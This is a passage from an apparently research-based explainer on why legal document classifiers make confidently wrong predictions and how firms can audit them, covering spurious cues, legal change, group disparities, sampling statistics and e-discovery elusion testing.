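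Suppose a firm's classifier gives its predictions on 5,000 contracts a score of 0.98, and 200 of them are wrong. These errors are confidently wrong predictions because their scores fall outside the review band, the range of scores sent to lawyers. Perfect calibration would not eliminate such errors, since a true 2% chance of error would still produce about 100 of them. The other 100 come from overconfidence. Recalibration would lower the score to 0.96, which correctly forecasts 200 errors but doesn't show which contracts contain them. The firm could find them by raising the band's upper limit above the score, but lawyers would then have to read all 5,000 contracts, or 25 for each error found.

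A reliability table reveals some causes of this kind of overconfidence, but it misses any flaw that the held-out cases share with the training data.

### Misleading cues

A classifier learns whatever correlates with the labels in its training texts, whether or not a lawyer would consider it relevant. *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (Santosh, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports an example from a dataset of about 11,000 ECtHR cases, labelled by whether the court found any violation. About 2,600 of the 7,000 training cases are complaints that the court declared inadmissible, which the dataset labels "no violation". Almost all of these texts open with a standard sentence giving the applicant's name, nationality and legal representation. In the other cases, that information appears in an earlier section that the dataset leaves out, so their facts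 have higher paragraph numbers. A classifier can therefore recognise many "no violation" cases from a paragraph number or the word "represented", without using anything about the complaint.

The classifier did rely on these cues. When the researchers removed the paragraph numbers from the test texts, its macro-F1 score (the average of the F1 scores for the two labels) fell from 81 out of 100 to 51, about what random guessing would achieve. Inserting "represented" into the facts of a violation case flipped the predicted label. The paragraphs that most influenced the classifier had a 29.7% overlap with those a legal expert had marked as relevant, compared with 28.2% for paragraphs picked at random. Azam and colleagues tested BayesJudge on the same dataset, so these cues may have affected their ECtHR results too.

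The 2022 study did not measure confidence, but a network probably becomes very confident when a cue is almost always right in the training data, because giving a score near 0 or 1 whenever the cue appears lowers the training loss. Held-out cases from the same database contain the same cue, so the reliability table looks good. If a legal-aid group then applies the classifier to new complaints that all begin with the applicant's name and lawyer, strong complaints could get scores near 0 for "violation".

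### Texts written after the outcome

Court staff finalise the fact section only once the outcome is known, so its wording can contain clues to the result. In *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues (2021) measured how much easier such texts are to classify. For some complaints, the court publishes a summary when it asks the government to respond, often years before the judgment. The researchers trained and tested the same classifiers on the same cases twice, once with the facts from the judgment and once with the earlier summary. The table gives macro-F1 scores for a transformer trained only on cases from years before those it was tested on.

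| Year of judgment | Facts from the judgment | Earlier summary |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 82 | 66 |
| 2017 | 84 | 66 |
| 2018 | 83 | 67 |
| 2019 | 92 | 64 |
| 2020 | 56 | 60 |

The score was 16 to 28 points lower with the earlier summary, except in 2020. Text length doesn't explain the gap, because a simpler word-based classifier did about as well as before when the researchers shortened the judgment facts to the length of the summaries. But the summaries give only the applicant's side, so part of the gap probably comes from missing information rather than clues in the drafting.

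A legal-aid group has to work from complaints, because no judgment exists yet. If it sets its review band using facts from judgments, the classifier will look more accurate on held-out cases than it is on complaints, and the test will probably miss many confident errors. The problem is widespread in research. *Legal Judgment Prediction* (Medvedeva and McBride, 2023) surveyed more than 150 papers in the field and concluded that only about 7% really predict court decisions.

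### Changed wording

A classifier can also fail when a text makes the same point in unfamiliar words. Azam and colleagues tested this with their overruling task. They trained on the original sentences from court opinions and tested on sentences that a paraphrasing model had put into plainer language, because complainants are often laypeople who don't write like judges. The table shows results with the full training data.

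| Model | Accuracy, original → paraphrased | Brier score, original → paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, baseline | 96.5% → 82.5% | 0.040 → 0.152 |
| BERT, BayesJudge | 96.5% → 88.1% | 0.032 → 0.112 |
| Legal-BERT, baseline | 97.2% → 85.6% | 0.023 → 0.125 |
| Legal-BERT, BayesJudge | 97.9% → 91.1% | 0.022 → 0.073 |
| Legal-RoBERTa, baseline | 88.9% → 68.3% | 0.104 → 0.288 |
| Legal-RoBERTa, BayesJudge | 92.3% → 81.3% | 0.047 → 0.164 |

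On a test set of about 480 sentences, baseline BERT's errors rose from about 17 to 84. Most of the new errors were missed overrulings, which rose from about 10 to 71 out of roughly 242. A lawyer relying on this classifier could cite an overruled decision.

Judging by the Brier scores, many of the new errors seem to have been confident. For baseline BERT, the error rate rose by 0.140 and the Brier score by 0.112, so the summed score rose by about 0.8 per additional error. A wrong prediction made with 0.55 confidence adds only 0.30 to that sum, while one made with 0.90 confidence adds 0.81. Some of the increase may come from correct predictions that became less confident, but a review band from 0.45 to 0.55, the range Azam and colleagues treat as borderline, would probably miss most of the new errors. Legal-RoBERTa's baseline Brier score of 0.288 is worse than the 0.25 a model would get by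 always predicting 0.5.

BayesJudge reduced the drop for all three models in the table, but the error rate of its best version still rose from 2.1% to 8.9%. The test may exaggerate the problem, because some paraphrases change the legal meaning. One changes "disapproves" to "disagrees" in describing a court's response to another court's decisions, but a court can disagree with a decision without overruling it.

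### Changes in the law and the caseload

A change in the law can make a prediction wrong without any change in the text. Suppose a legislature raises the minimum notice period in consumer contracts from 14 to 30 days. A classifier trained on older contracts will still give a 14-day clause a score near 1 for "compliant", because the clause looks like the compliant ones in its training data.

Laws change often enough for this to matter. *NitiBench+* (2026), a set of 1,670 Thai legal questions, draws on decisions from 1949 to 2026. Of these questions, 25% cite at least one provision that has since been repealed, and another 46% cite at least one that has since been amended but no repealed ones. Still, 65% of the individual citations are current.

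*Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (2026) found that a classifier trained on Ukrainian court decisions from before the war lost 27.9 percentage points in performance when tested on decisions made after the full-scale invasion. By comparison, the best and worst language models in the study differed by at most 12.1 points on any one task. Models trained on recent decisions lost less when tested on old ones, probably because courts still apply pre-war statutes alongside the wartime laws.

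*Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) describes an earlier study, ChronosLex, in which classifiers trained on older legal texts did substantially worse on later ones. *CALRK-Bench* (2026) cites LawShift, a 2025 study in which large language models often failed to adjust their judgments after lawmakers revised a statute.

Performance can also drop sharply for no apparent reason. In the test by Medvedeva and colleagues, the transformer's score on judgment facts fell from 92 for 2019 cases to 56 for 2020 cases. It labelled about 212 of the 342 violations in 2020 as "no violation". The researchers compared the 2020 cases with those from earlier years by length, vocabulary, mix of states and format, and found nothing that explained the drop.

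These legal studies measured accuracy, but not how confident the classifiers were in their new errors. The best evidence on confidence comes from images. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of satellite images, setting aside the least confident 10% of predictions improved accuracy on clean images. As the images became more corrupted, the gain shrank to zero, and for the most overconfident models accuracy fell. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* found a similar pattern with synthetic data and photographs, where selective classifiers fell further behind an ideal one as the new data became less like the training data. Sending low-confidence predictions to human review may therefore work worst when the classifier makes the most mistakes.

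### Labels that are wrong or arbitrary

Besides the misleading opening sentence, the inadmissible ECtHR complaints have a labelling problem. Santosh and colleagues point out that "no violation" is the wrong label for many of them, because the court rejected them on formal grounds, such as a missed deadline, and never examined their merits. A classifier trained on these labels can learn to confidently predict "no violation" for complaints that might have succeeded if the applicant had filed on time. The test cases have the same faulty labels, so these predictions count as correct and even a perfect reliability table would not reveal them.

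Some labels are uncertain even when nobody has made a mistake. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2025) studies cases about the right to a fair trial and treats the decisions of the Grand Chamber, the ECtHR's highest body, as the true labels. The Grand Chamber hears very few cases, and nobody knows how it would have decided the rest. The paper compares nine ways of handling the cases it didn't hear in training, such as keeping the ordinary chamber's decision or using only unanimous decisions.

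The choice of training labels could reverse a confident prediction. One case had an average "violation" score of 0.93 when the training labels counted a case as a violation if at least one judge voted for one. When the training data included only unanimous cases, its average score was 0.02. With a review band from 0.10 to 0.90, neither prediction would go to a human. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such reversals are. Their classifiers were also weak, even though they produced scores close to 0 and 1. With ordinary labels, the correlation between predictions and outcomes in the chamber cases was only about 0.14, where 0 means no better than chance.

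### Long documents

A confident score may also be based on only part of a document. Steging and Zbiegień used a model that accepts up to 4,096 tokens. About 85% of the ordinary chamber cases in their training data fit within that limit, but only 46% of the Grand Chamber cases do, so they kept the beginning and end of longer texts and cut the middle. The transformer used by Medvedeva and colleagues processed at most 128 tokens from each of the first eight facts. They note that the opening facts are usually about procedure and the applicant, while later ones often relate more closely to the alleged violation. A lawyer can't tell from a score of 0.97 whether the input included the decisive paragraph.

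Even when a classifier can process the whole document, averaging can obscure the one passage that matters. Suppose a privilege classifier gives each paragraph a raw score and averages the results. A paragraph of legal advice scores 8 and every routine paragraph scores −3. In a three-paragraph email with one paragraph of advice, the average is 0.67, which the logistic function converts to a 0.66 probability of privilege. In a 40-paragraph email chain with the same advice, the average is −2.7 and the probability is 0.06. A firm that reviews documents with probabilities between 0.10 and 0.90 would review the short email and release the long one unread.

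Using the highest paragraph score instead of the average would avoid this dilution, but then one misclassified paragraph could make a long document look privileged. Santosh and colleagues used a related method in their 2024 study of selective prediction. Their classifiers pool the paragraphs by keeping the largest value in each position, so a strong signal from one paragraph can survive.

### Why ensembles and dropout repeat these errors

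Averaging several networks works well when their errors are unrelated. If five networks are each wrong on 4% of documents, independently, the chance that all five are wrong on the same document is 0.04⁵, or about one in ten million, so disagreement would reveal almost every error. But networks trained on the same texts tend to learn the same cues and the same faulty labels. If 100 of the 200 wrongly labelled contracts contain the outdated 14-day clause, all five networks will probably label them compliant with high confidence.

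The ECtHR case with scores of 0.93 and 0.02 shows that agreement between networks can be misleading. Each score is the average of seven networks trained on largely different violation cases. For the average to be 0.02, all seven must have scored below 0.2, and for it to be 0.93, none can have scored much below 0.5. Seven networks therefore agreed on "no violation" with one set of labels, while seven others almost certainly agreed on "violation" with another.

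Monte Carlo dropout doesn't prevent this either. The baseline models in the paraphrase test used it, and their accuracy still fell sharply. In the earlier comparison, dropout ranked errors on ECtHR cases better than plain probabilities did, but those test cases came from the same court database as the training cases. The comparison therefore shows little about how well dropout works on unfamiliar wording or a different type of document.

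### Unequal effects on groups

A review scheme can cut the overall error rate while correcting few of the errors that affect one group. Suppose a legal-aid group classifies 900 complaints written by lawyers and 100 written by applicants. The applicants use everyday language that is rare in the training data, so the classifier makes more errors on their complaints. It also makes a larger share of those errors with high confidence, so the scheme doesn't send them to review.

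| | Written by lawyers | Written by applicants | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Errors before review | 72 (8%) | 20 (20%) | 92 (9.2%) |
| Flagged predictions | 200 | 20 | 220 |
| Errors among them | 54 | 4 | 58 |
| Errors among automated predictions | 18 of 700 (2.6%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 34 of 780 (4.4%) |

Overall, the error rate among automated predictions is less than half the original rate. For complaints written by applicants, however, it is still 20%, so flagging worked no better than choosing these complaints for review at random. If lawyers correct every flagged error, the final error rate is 16% for complaints written by applicants and 2% for the rest. Applicants who wrote their own complaints were 2.5 times as likely as other applicants to get a wrong label before review, and are 8 times as likely afterwards.

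In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), Jones, Sagawa and colleagues found, across five datasets of images and text, that keeping only a model's most confident predictions can widen accuracy gaps between groups. They defined each group by its true label and whether a misleading cue was present. In one text dataset, the model had to decide how two sentences relate, and the cue was negation words. Keeping the most confident half of the predictions raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 points. In a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity, where the cue was a mention of Christianity, accuracy in the worst group rose at some confidence thresholds and fell at others. Measuring confidence with Monte Carlo dropout instead of the model's plain probabilities gave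 similar results.

They also explain when review makes the automated predictions for a group less accurate. For a yes-or-no label and a confidence of $c$, they define a prediction's margin as:

$$m=\pm\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

A prediction's margin is the model's confidence in it, counted as positive if the prediction is right and negative if it is wrong. Flagging the least confident predictions removes the margins closest to zero on both sides. If a group's margins have a symmetric distribution, such as a bell curve, a stricter threshold raises accuracy on the group's remaining predictions when its initial accuracy is above 50% and lowers it when its initial accuracy is below 50%.

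Suppose two groups have normally distributed margins with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 for group A and −0.25 for group B. The classifier is right 84% of the time for A and 40% for B. If lawyers review every prediction with a confidence below 0.88 (a margin between −1 and 1), accuracy on the remaining predictions rises to 96% for A but falls to 32% for B. A legal classifier could plausibly be right less than half the time on a small group where a strong cue is misleading, such as well-founded complaints that begin like inadmissible ones.

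#### When one group gets more review

Groups that are rare in the training data may also get more uncertain predictions, and therefore more human review. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) analyse whether this could be unlawful discrimination in the United Kingdom. They consider two hypothetical systems, one for consumer credit and one for predicting reoffending. In both, a human makes the final decision, and the system withholds its prediction when the uncertainty exceeds a threshold. People in under-represented groups would then more often get a decision made without the model's help, which may take longer and depend more on the individual decision-maker.

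Sargeant and colleagues think this is unlikely to be direct discrimination, because uncertainty has many causes and is not a close enough stand-in for a characteristic such as race or sex. They see a greater risk of indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. An organisation can defend such a rule as a proportionate way to reach a legitimate aim, but it would have to explain why less harmful options, such as recalibrating the model or using a separate threshold for each group, would not work. Its defence is weaker if the unequal uncertainty comes from poor calibration it could have corrected.

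They prefer selective friction, where the decision-maker always sees the prediction, with a yellow flag if it is uncertain. They consider this easier to justify legally because it keeps the information and puts everyone through the same process. They don't claim that it leads to better decisions. A lender might respond to the flag by rejecting someone whom the model had tentatively rated a good risk. They also cite evidence that most overrides by lenders are no better than random or favour groups that already have an advantage. Selective friction also doesn't help catch confident errors, because these reach the decision-maker without a flag.

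### What the remedies achieve

The cheapest remedy is to remove misleading cues before training. When Santosh and colleagues deleted the paragraph numbers from the ECtHR training texts, the macro-F1 score rose slightly, from 81.2 to 82.7. To find less obvious cues, they trained simple decision trees to predict the outcome from words and phrases, then asked an ECtHR expert which of the most predictive terms were legally irrelevant. A firm could do the same with its own documents in a few hours of a lawyer's time.

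They then used adversarial training to stop the classifier from relying on those words, the length of the text or the state involved. Additional networks learn to predict each of these from the classifier's internal representation of a case, and training changes the representation so that their predictions fail. On the test cases for the any-violation task, this raised the overlap with the paragraphs the expert chose from 31.5% to 34.5% and lowered the macro-F1 score by about one point. The classifier therefore still relied mostly on paragraphs that the expert did not consider relevant.

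Out-of-distribution detection sends a text to a lawyer if it looks unlike the training texts, regardless of the classifier's confidence. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) recommends statistical tests that compare a network's internal features on new and old cases. It also suggests giving more weight to the labelled cases that most resemble the new ones, or adapting the model to the new data.

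Such a detector could flag complaints in everyday language or a type of document absent from the training data. It would not flag the 14-day notice clause, because the text is familiar and only the law has changed. It might also miss a shift like the one in the 2020 ECtHR cases, whose vocabulary and length were not unusual compared with earlier years. In *Beyond Accuracy*, the models' confidence didn't reveal that shift either. There is little evidence yet on how many confident errors a detector would catch in legal text, so a firm still has to check a sample of its automated predictions.

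The evidence for using newer training data is stronger. *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) tested classifiers on Ukrainian court decisions from three periods and found that retraining one model in chronological order as new decisions arrived reduced the damage from change over time. It recommends this over training a separate model for each period. A model pretrained on legal texts from many periods and countries did substantially worse on the Ukrainian decisions than a general-purpose version, possibly because most of those texts were in English. A simple classifier based on word frequencies beat the neural models, with an average F1 score of 79.8 against 63 to 65. A firm is therefore likely to gain more from recent documents of the kind it reviews than from a larger mixed collection.

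Santosh and colleagues found that penalising confident errors during training improved the ranking of errors on ECtHR cases without reducing accuracy. They also tried Gambler's loss, which gives the classifier the option to abstain during training. Accuracy stayed about the same, but the ranking of errors got worse. Neither method can do much about a cue that is almost always right in the training data, because such a cue produces hardly any errors to penalise.

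To reduce unequal effects on groups, Jones and colleagues tested a training method that minimises the error of the worst-performing group instead of the average error. Accuracy was much more similar across groups before any predictions were set aside. Setting aside uncertain predictions then improved accuracy for the worst-performing group on all five datasets, although small gaps remained on two of the image datasets. The method requires a group label for every training text. A legal-aid organisation would know which applicants wrote their own complaints, but it may have no record of their ethnicity or disability.

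## Auditing the predictions that were not flagged

Lawyers who read only the flagged predictions never learn how often the others are wrong. Suppose a privilege classifier processes 100,000 emails. Lawyers read the 10,000 flagged ones and find that 4,000 are privileged. The classifier labels the other 90,000 "not privileged", and the firm plans to release them unread. If 900 of those are privileged, the lawyers' review won't reveal it.

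Updating the classifier with the lawyers' labels alone can make it worse. Of the flagged emails, 40% are privileged, compared with 4.9% of the whole collection, so a classifier retrained only on flagged emails learns a base rate about eight times too high. Recalibration can also fail, because the lawyers' labels cover only the scores inside the review band. If those scores are accurate, temperature scaling leaves a confidence of 0.98 unchanged even if only 96% of such predictions are right.

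The firm therefore needs labels for a random sample of the automated predictions. If it also uses these labels for retraining or recalibration, it should weight each one by the number of emails it represents. If it samples 300 of 90,000 emails, each one counts 300 times as much as a flagged email. Weights this large make the result depend heavily on a few labels, so a larger sample is better for this purpose.

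### What a clean sample leaves open

If lawyers read 300 of the 90,000 emails and find no errors, the exact binomial bound puts the error rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. There could still be up to about 900 errors, which would cost $540,000 at $600 per disclosure. The audit costs $1,500 at $5 per email.

If there are 450 errors, a random sample of 300 emails will contain none of them about 22% of the time. If the only errors are 90 missed emails from one in-house lawyer, the sample will contain none of them about 74% of the time. To show that at most 100 errors remain, the firm would have to review about 2,700 emails and find no errors, at a cost of $13,500.

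The usual formula for a margin of error fails when the audit sample contains no errors. It adds and subtracts about two standard errors, but the standard error is then zero, so the estimate looks certain. Flater (2019), in *Unreliable evidence in binary classification problems*, recommends the exact interval instead. Flater also shows that a large sample doesn't help if it contains few cases of the relevant kind. If a test gives only one positive result and that result is right, the 95% interval for the accuracy of its positive results runs from 3% to 100%, however many negative results there are. An audit of 1,000 ECtHR predictions might include only one "violation" prediction for a rare article, so the firm should draw a separate sample for each label that matters.

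Many e-discovery teams have used samples of 2,399 documents, which *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) calls an "odd fixation". A sample of that size estimates a rate to within two percentage points, which is little use when the rate should be well below 1%. But if all 2,399 predictions are correct, the exact upper bound on the error rate is about 0.12%, or about 110 of the 90,000 emails.

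Repeating an audit until it succeeds makes the result too optimistic. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes this as a common practice: a team that fails the test adds the sample to the training data, continues the review and tests again. If the true error rate stays at 0.5%, the chance of drawing at least one sample of 300 with no errors rises from 22% with one attempt to 53% with three. A firm should fix the number of attempts in advance and correct the bound for that number, as it would when testing several thresholds.

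### Weighting the sample by score or cost

In a uniform sample, every automated prediction has the same chance of selection. The firm can instead sample more heavily where it expects errors, as long as every prediction has some chance of selection and the firm records that chance. The estimated number of errors is then:

$$\hat{E}=\sum_i \frac{e_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here $e_i$ is 1 if audited prediction $i$ is wrong and 0 if it is right, and $\pi_i$ is the probability of selecting that prediction for the audit. Suppose the review band starts at a 0.05 probability of privilege, and the firm audits 300 emails from each of two score ranges below 0.05.

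| | Scores 0.01–0.05 | Scores below 0.01 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated predictions | 10,000 | 80,000 | 90,000 |
| Audited | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Errors found | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Emails represented by each audited one | 33.3 | 266.7 | – |
| Estimated errors | 200 | 267 | 467 |

Without reweighting, the firm would extrapolate from 7 errors in 600 to about 1,050 in the collection, more than twice the correct estimate. If the estimated rates are right, a uniform sample of 600 would contain only about three errors. The weighted sample therefore gives the firm more errors to learn from, and its estimate of the total is almost as precise, with a standard error of about 278 compared with about 264 for a uniform sample.

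Sampling even more heavily from the upper range is risky. If the firm took 540 emails from the upper range and only 60 from the lower one, the 60 would contain no errors about 82% of the time. The estimate would then be around 200 errors instead of 467, because it would leave out all the errors in the lower range, where the classifier was most confident.

Weighting the audit sample by cost puts more of it where mistakes are expensive. Suppose the classifier marks 60,000 documents for release and 30,000 for the privilege log. At the prices given by Oard and colleagues' first expert, a wrongful release costs $600 and a wrongful log entry $150. If the two error rates are similar, the firm can estimate the total cost most precisely by sampling each group in proportion to its number of documents times the price of an error, a ratio of eight to one. In an audit of 540 documents, 480 come from the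 release pile, each representing 125 documents, and 60 come from the log, each representing 500. If lawyers find four errors in the release sample and one in the log sample, the firm estimates 500 errors of each kind, with wrongful releases costing $300,000 and wrongful log entries $75,000.

### The elusion test in litigation

American litigators audit the documents they have set aside as not responsive, called the null set. Elusion is the share of the null set that is actually responsive. In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* (2018), the plaintiffs asked for a random sample of the null set to estimate elusion. The defendants proposed only that the parties discuss more search terms if the plaintiffs reasonably believed that categories of documents were missing.

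Many responsive documents can remain in the null set even when the elusion rate is low. eDiscovery Today's *Elusion Testing* (2023) reports that in a 2023 patent dispute, Deal Genius tested 2,397 documents from its null set and found two responsive ones, a rate of about 0.08%. According to the law firm Sidley, the court's special master calculated that about 530 responsive documents would remain in a null set of about 660,000, though eDiscovery Today gives the size as 590,706. Because the test found only two responsive documents, the 95% interval for the number remaining is wide, from about 60 to 1,800 for the smaller null set. The special master later concluded from an additional search that the parties should consider more search terms.

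Elusion also differs from recall, the share of all responsive documents that the review found:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{found}}{\text{found}+\text{elusion}\times\text{size of null set}}$$

The table applies this to three collections of 100,000 documents, each with a null set of 90,000 and an elusion rate of 1%.

| Responsive share of collection | Found | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |
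| 1.8% | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| 1.2% | 300 | 900 | 25% |

When responsive documents are rare, even a useless review has low elusion. If 1% of a collection is responsive and the party sets everything aside, elusion is 1% and recall is zero.

Recall is also much harder to estimate precisely than elusion. Suppose lawyers test 1,500 documents from the null set in the middle row and find 15 responsive ones. The 95% interval for elusion is about 0.6% to 1.6%, but the interval for recall is 38% to 64%. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticises describing samples by their margin of error, because doing so implies that recall estimates are equally precise.

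Dimm, in *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing*, says that estimating recall requires a sample of about 400 divided by the base rate, or 20,000 documents if 2% are responsive. A test that passes only if the sample contains no responsive documents needs about 12 divided by the base rate, or 600. But Dimm warns that good reviews often fail this test. A review with 90% recall would have an average of 1.2 responsive documents in the sample and would fail about 70% of the time.

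#### Errors outside the null set

An elusion test assumes that reviewers correctly labelled every document they read. In *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, Douglas Forrest gives a hypothetical example with five million documents. Forrest samples three groups and scales each result up to the size of its group.

| | Reviewed, labelled responsive | Reviewed, labelled not responsive | Unreviewed |
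|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Sampled | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Responsive in sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated responsive | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

Recall appears to be 76% (250,000 out of 330,000) when estimated from the unreviewed sample alone, but it is 37% (225,000 out of 605,000) when estimated from all three samples. Forrest, who has advised plaintiffs in both the *Uber* and *Insulin Pricing* litigation, reports that the courts in those cases rejected proposals to sample only the unreviewed documents (an elusion sample) and required samples from the reviewed documents too.

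*Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) compared the elusion test with a blind check of reviewed and unreviewed documents in an Irish lawsuit over a failed insurer. Ten barristers used two tools to search 169,000 documents for ten groups of requests. Six groups had both estimates of a commercial tool's recall. The elusion test's estimate was 16 to 36 percentage points higher than the blind check's for five of these groups and 14 points lower for the sixth.

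They blame small samples, the assumption that earlier labels are correct, and reviewers who know they are not supposed to find anything. However, when an independent reviewer read the same elusion samples, estimated recall fell from 91% to 40% for one group and rose from 67% to 93% for another, so bias in one direction can't explain all the differences. The blind check may also be flawed, because the published formula adds up responsive documents from samples of different groups with no stated scaling to group size. Two members of the team also developed the competing tool, which did better in the study.

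### Validation in a current review tool

Relativity's aiR for Review, the language-model tool described earlier, has a validation step that users run before applying their prompt to the whole collection. Relativity's *Setting up aiR for Review prompt criteria validation* describes the setup:

1. The user chooses a sample size (1,000 documents by default), an estimate of the responsive share (25%) and a margin of error for recall (5%).
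2. The software draws a random sample from the collection, and the model scores it.
3. Lawyers label every document in the sample.
4. The user examines the results, then accepts them or rejects them and revises the prompt.

The defaults suit a collection with many responsive documents. If 25% of the documents are responsive, the sample contains about 250 of them, enough to estimate a recall of 80% to within five points. If only 2% are responsive, the sample contains about 20, and if the model finds 16 of those, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from 56% to 94%. Estimating recall to within five points would then take a sample of about 12,500 documents.

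Relativity's *Prompt Criteria validation statistics* gives the calculations, which use exact intervals and treat the lawyers' labels as correct. Because the sample is drawn from the whole collection, it can reveal responsive documents on both sides of the cutoff. Documents that the model could not process count only towards a separate error rate, so the recall figure doesn't cover them. The calculations also leave out documents that lawyers skip. Relativity's *Review validation statistics* describes a stricter end-of-review test, which counts a skipped document against the review.

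Some settings can make the results look better than they are. Lawyers see the model's predictions by default, which Relativity warns may bias them towards agreeing, so a firm should hide the predictions. The sample may also include documents that the user worked with while writing the prompt, and the firm should exclude these if it can. The user can also move the cutoff score and watch the statistics change before accepting them, so the firm should fix the cutoff in advance or test it on a fresh sample.

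### Searching for hidden errors

Random audits measure the error rate but find few errors. Targeted searches can find more but can't measure the rate because nobody knows what share of the errors they catch. A firm can use both by searching first, correcting the errors it finds, and then auditing a random sample of the remaining predictions.

One method is to score parts of a document separately. In *A Framework for Explainable Text Classification in Legal Document Review*, Mahoney, Gronvall and colleagues (2019) divided documents into overlapping snippets of 50 to 200 words and scored each snippet with the classifier they had trained on whole documents. They then looked for documents with a low overall score but a high-scoring snippet.

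Mahoney and colleagues give an example from the public emails of Jeb Bush, a former governor of Florida, using a classifier trained to find messages about protecting manatees. One email chain scored 34.82 out of 100, below the cutoff of 50. A snippet objecting to speedboat races in manatee habitat scored 86.95, and the chain without it scored 2.92. The rest of the chain was a long discussion of administrative matters, which lowered the overall score. They report similar results in confidential cases but don't say how many errors they found or how many snippets they checked.

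Long documents could cause many false alarms because they contain many snippets. In their main experiment, responsive documents averaged 39 snippets of 50 words. If 1% of harmless snippets scored above the cutoff, independently of one another, about 32% of harmless documents of that length would need review. A firm should therefore use labelled documents to set a separate, higher cutoff for snippets. The method also can't correct a classifier that misunderstands the key passage itself, such as the outdated 14-day notice clause.

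A second model can find errors that the first one repeats in every snippet. The firm runs both on the automated predictions and sends the disagreements to lawyers. The Irish study suggests how much a second model could find. For requests about a bank's loans and guarantees, reviewers using the commercial tool found about 1,080 responsive documents. The elusion test estimated the tool's recall at 91%, which implies a total of about 1,190. The same team found about 2,400 using the competing tool.

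Those two tools used simple classifiers and differed mainly in how they chose the next documents to review. Models that process text differently should share fewer errors. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes a 2026 study in which the law firm Redgrave ran aiR for Review, which uses a language model, and an older classifier with a 24-person review team on the same 45,004 documents. aiR for Review found 88% of the responsive documents and the team found 64%, although ACEDS reports that an elusion test had put the team's recall at 100%. The study attributes the gap to responsive documents that reviewers had wrongly rejected, so a firm should also compare the second model's predictions with the human labels.

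Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than a random audit, since both models may have learned from outdated law. The firm can test the second model on errors found in its random audit. If the second model disagrees with the first on only two of ten known errors, reviewing the predictions where they disagree will probably miss most of the undetected errors.

### When to recalibrate or suspend automation

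An audit applies only to the classifier and collection the firm tested. Relativity's *Prompt Criteria validation in Review Center* requires a new validation when the user changes the prompt or adds or removes documents. A firm should also repeat the validation when a supplier updates the underlying model.

A shift in the scores is the easiest warning to get when documents keep arriving. If a classifier normally flags 20% of 1,000 predictions a week, chance will move that share by more than 2.5 percentage points in only about one week in 20. A rise to 25% should prompt a new audit, and so should a fall to 15%, because the classifier may have become more confident without becoming more accurate. The firm should label new cases before recalibrating, since a shift in scores doesn't show whether the base rate, the wording or something else has changed.

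A rise in the errors that audits find is more direct evidence, but small audits are slow to detect it. With a normal error rate of 1%, a monthly audit of 300 predictions finds three errors on average and eight or more only about 1% of the time, so eight would be a reasonable trigger. But if the true rate doubled to 2%, a single audit would find eight or more only about a quarter of the time. Pooling three months of audits and using a trigger of 17 errors would raise the chance of detection to roughly 60%, with about the same risk of a false alarm. If errors are expensive, the firm may prefer a lower trigger and more false alarms.

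Recalibration is enough if the classifier still generally gives its errors less extreme scores than its correct predictions and only the probabilities are wrong. If many errors have scores as extreme as those of correct predictions, the firm should suspend automation for the affected label or document type and send all of those predictions to lawyers.

When a new statute or leading case changes the law, the firm should suspend automation of the affected predictions before an audit finds any errors, because the classifier's scores may not change. In the example of the 14-day notice clause, a lawyer should identify the affected clauses, and the firm should stop automating predictions about them from the day the law takes effect. Automation can resume once the firm has retrained the classifier and certified its error rate again on cases labelled under the new law.

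## What human reviewers do with flagged cases

Most reported gains from uncertainty-based review are calculated on the assumption that the human reviewer is always right. The classifier in the earlier example makes 80 errors in 1,000 predictions and flags 200 of them, including 56 of the errors. A perfect reviewer would leave only the 24 unflagged errors, raising overall accuracy from 92% to 97.6%. A reviewer who gets 15% of the flagged cases wrong would leave another 30 errors, for a total of 54 and an accuracy of 94.6%.

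If this reviewer is equally likely to err whether or not the classifier was right, about 8 of the 30 errors are classifier errors the reviewer missed, and the other 22 are correct predictions the reviewer changed. At $5 per review, each error removed costs about $38 instead of $18.

The same reviewer could add errors outside the band. If they reviewed all 1,000 cases and got 15% wrong, there would be 150 errors, almost twice as many as the classifier makes alone. Reviewers probably do better on easy cases, but the classifier is wrong on only 3% of the cases outside the band, which is hard to beat. Inside the band it is wrong 28% of the time, so any reviewer who is wrong less often than that improves the result.

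### How often legal reviewers disagree

The Redgrave comparison of aiR for Review with a team of lawyers, described earlier, gives some idea of how often reviewers err. Its 45,004 documents came from a public archive on the opioid industry. Keeling explains in *Results Are In* that a document counted as responsive only if it had evidence that someone had complied with federal requirements, violated them or recklessly disregarded them. Mentioning opioid sales was not enough. An expert labelled a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing any predictions and found 73 responsive.

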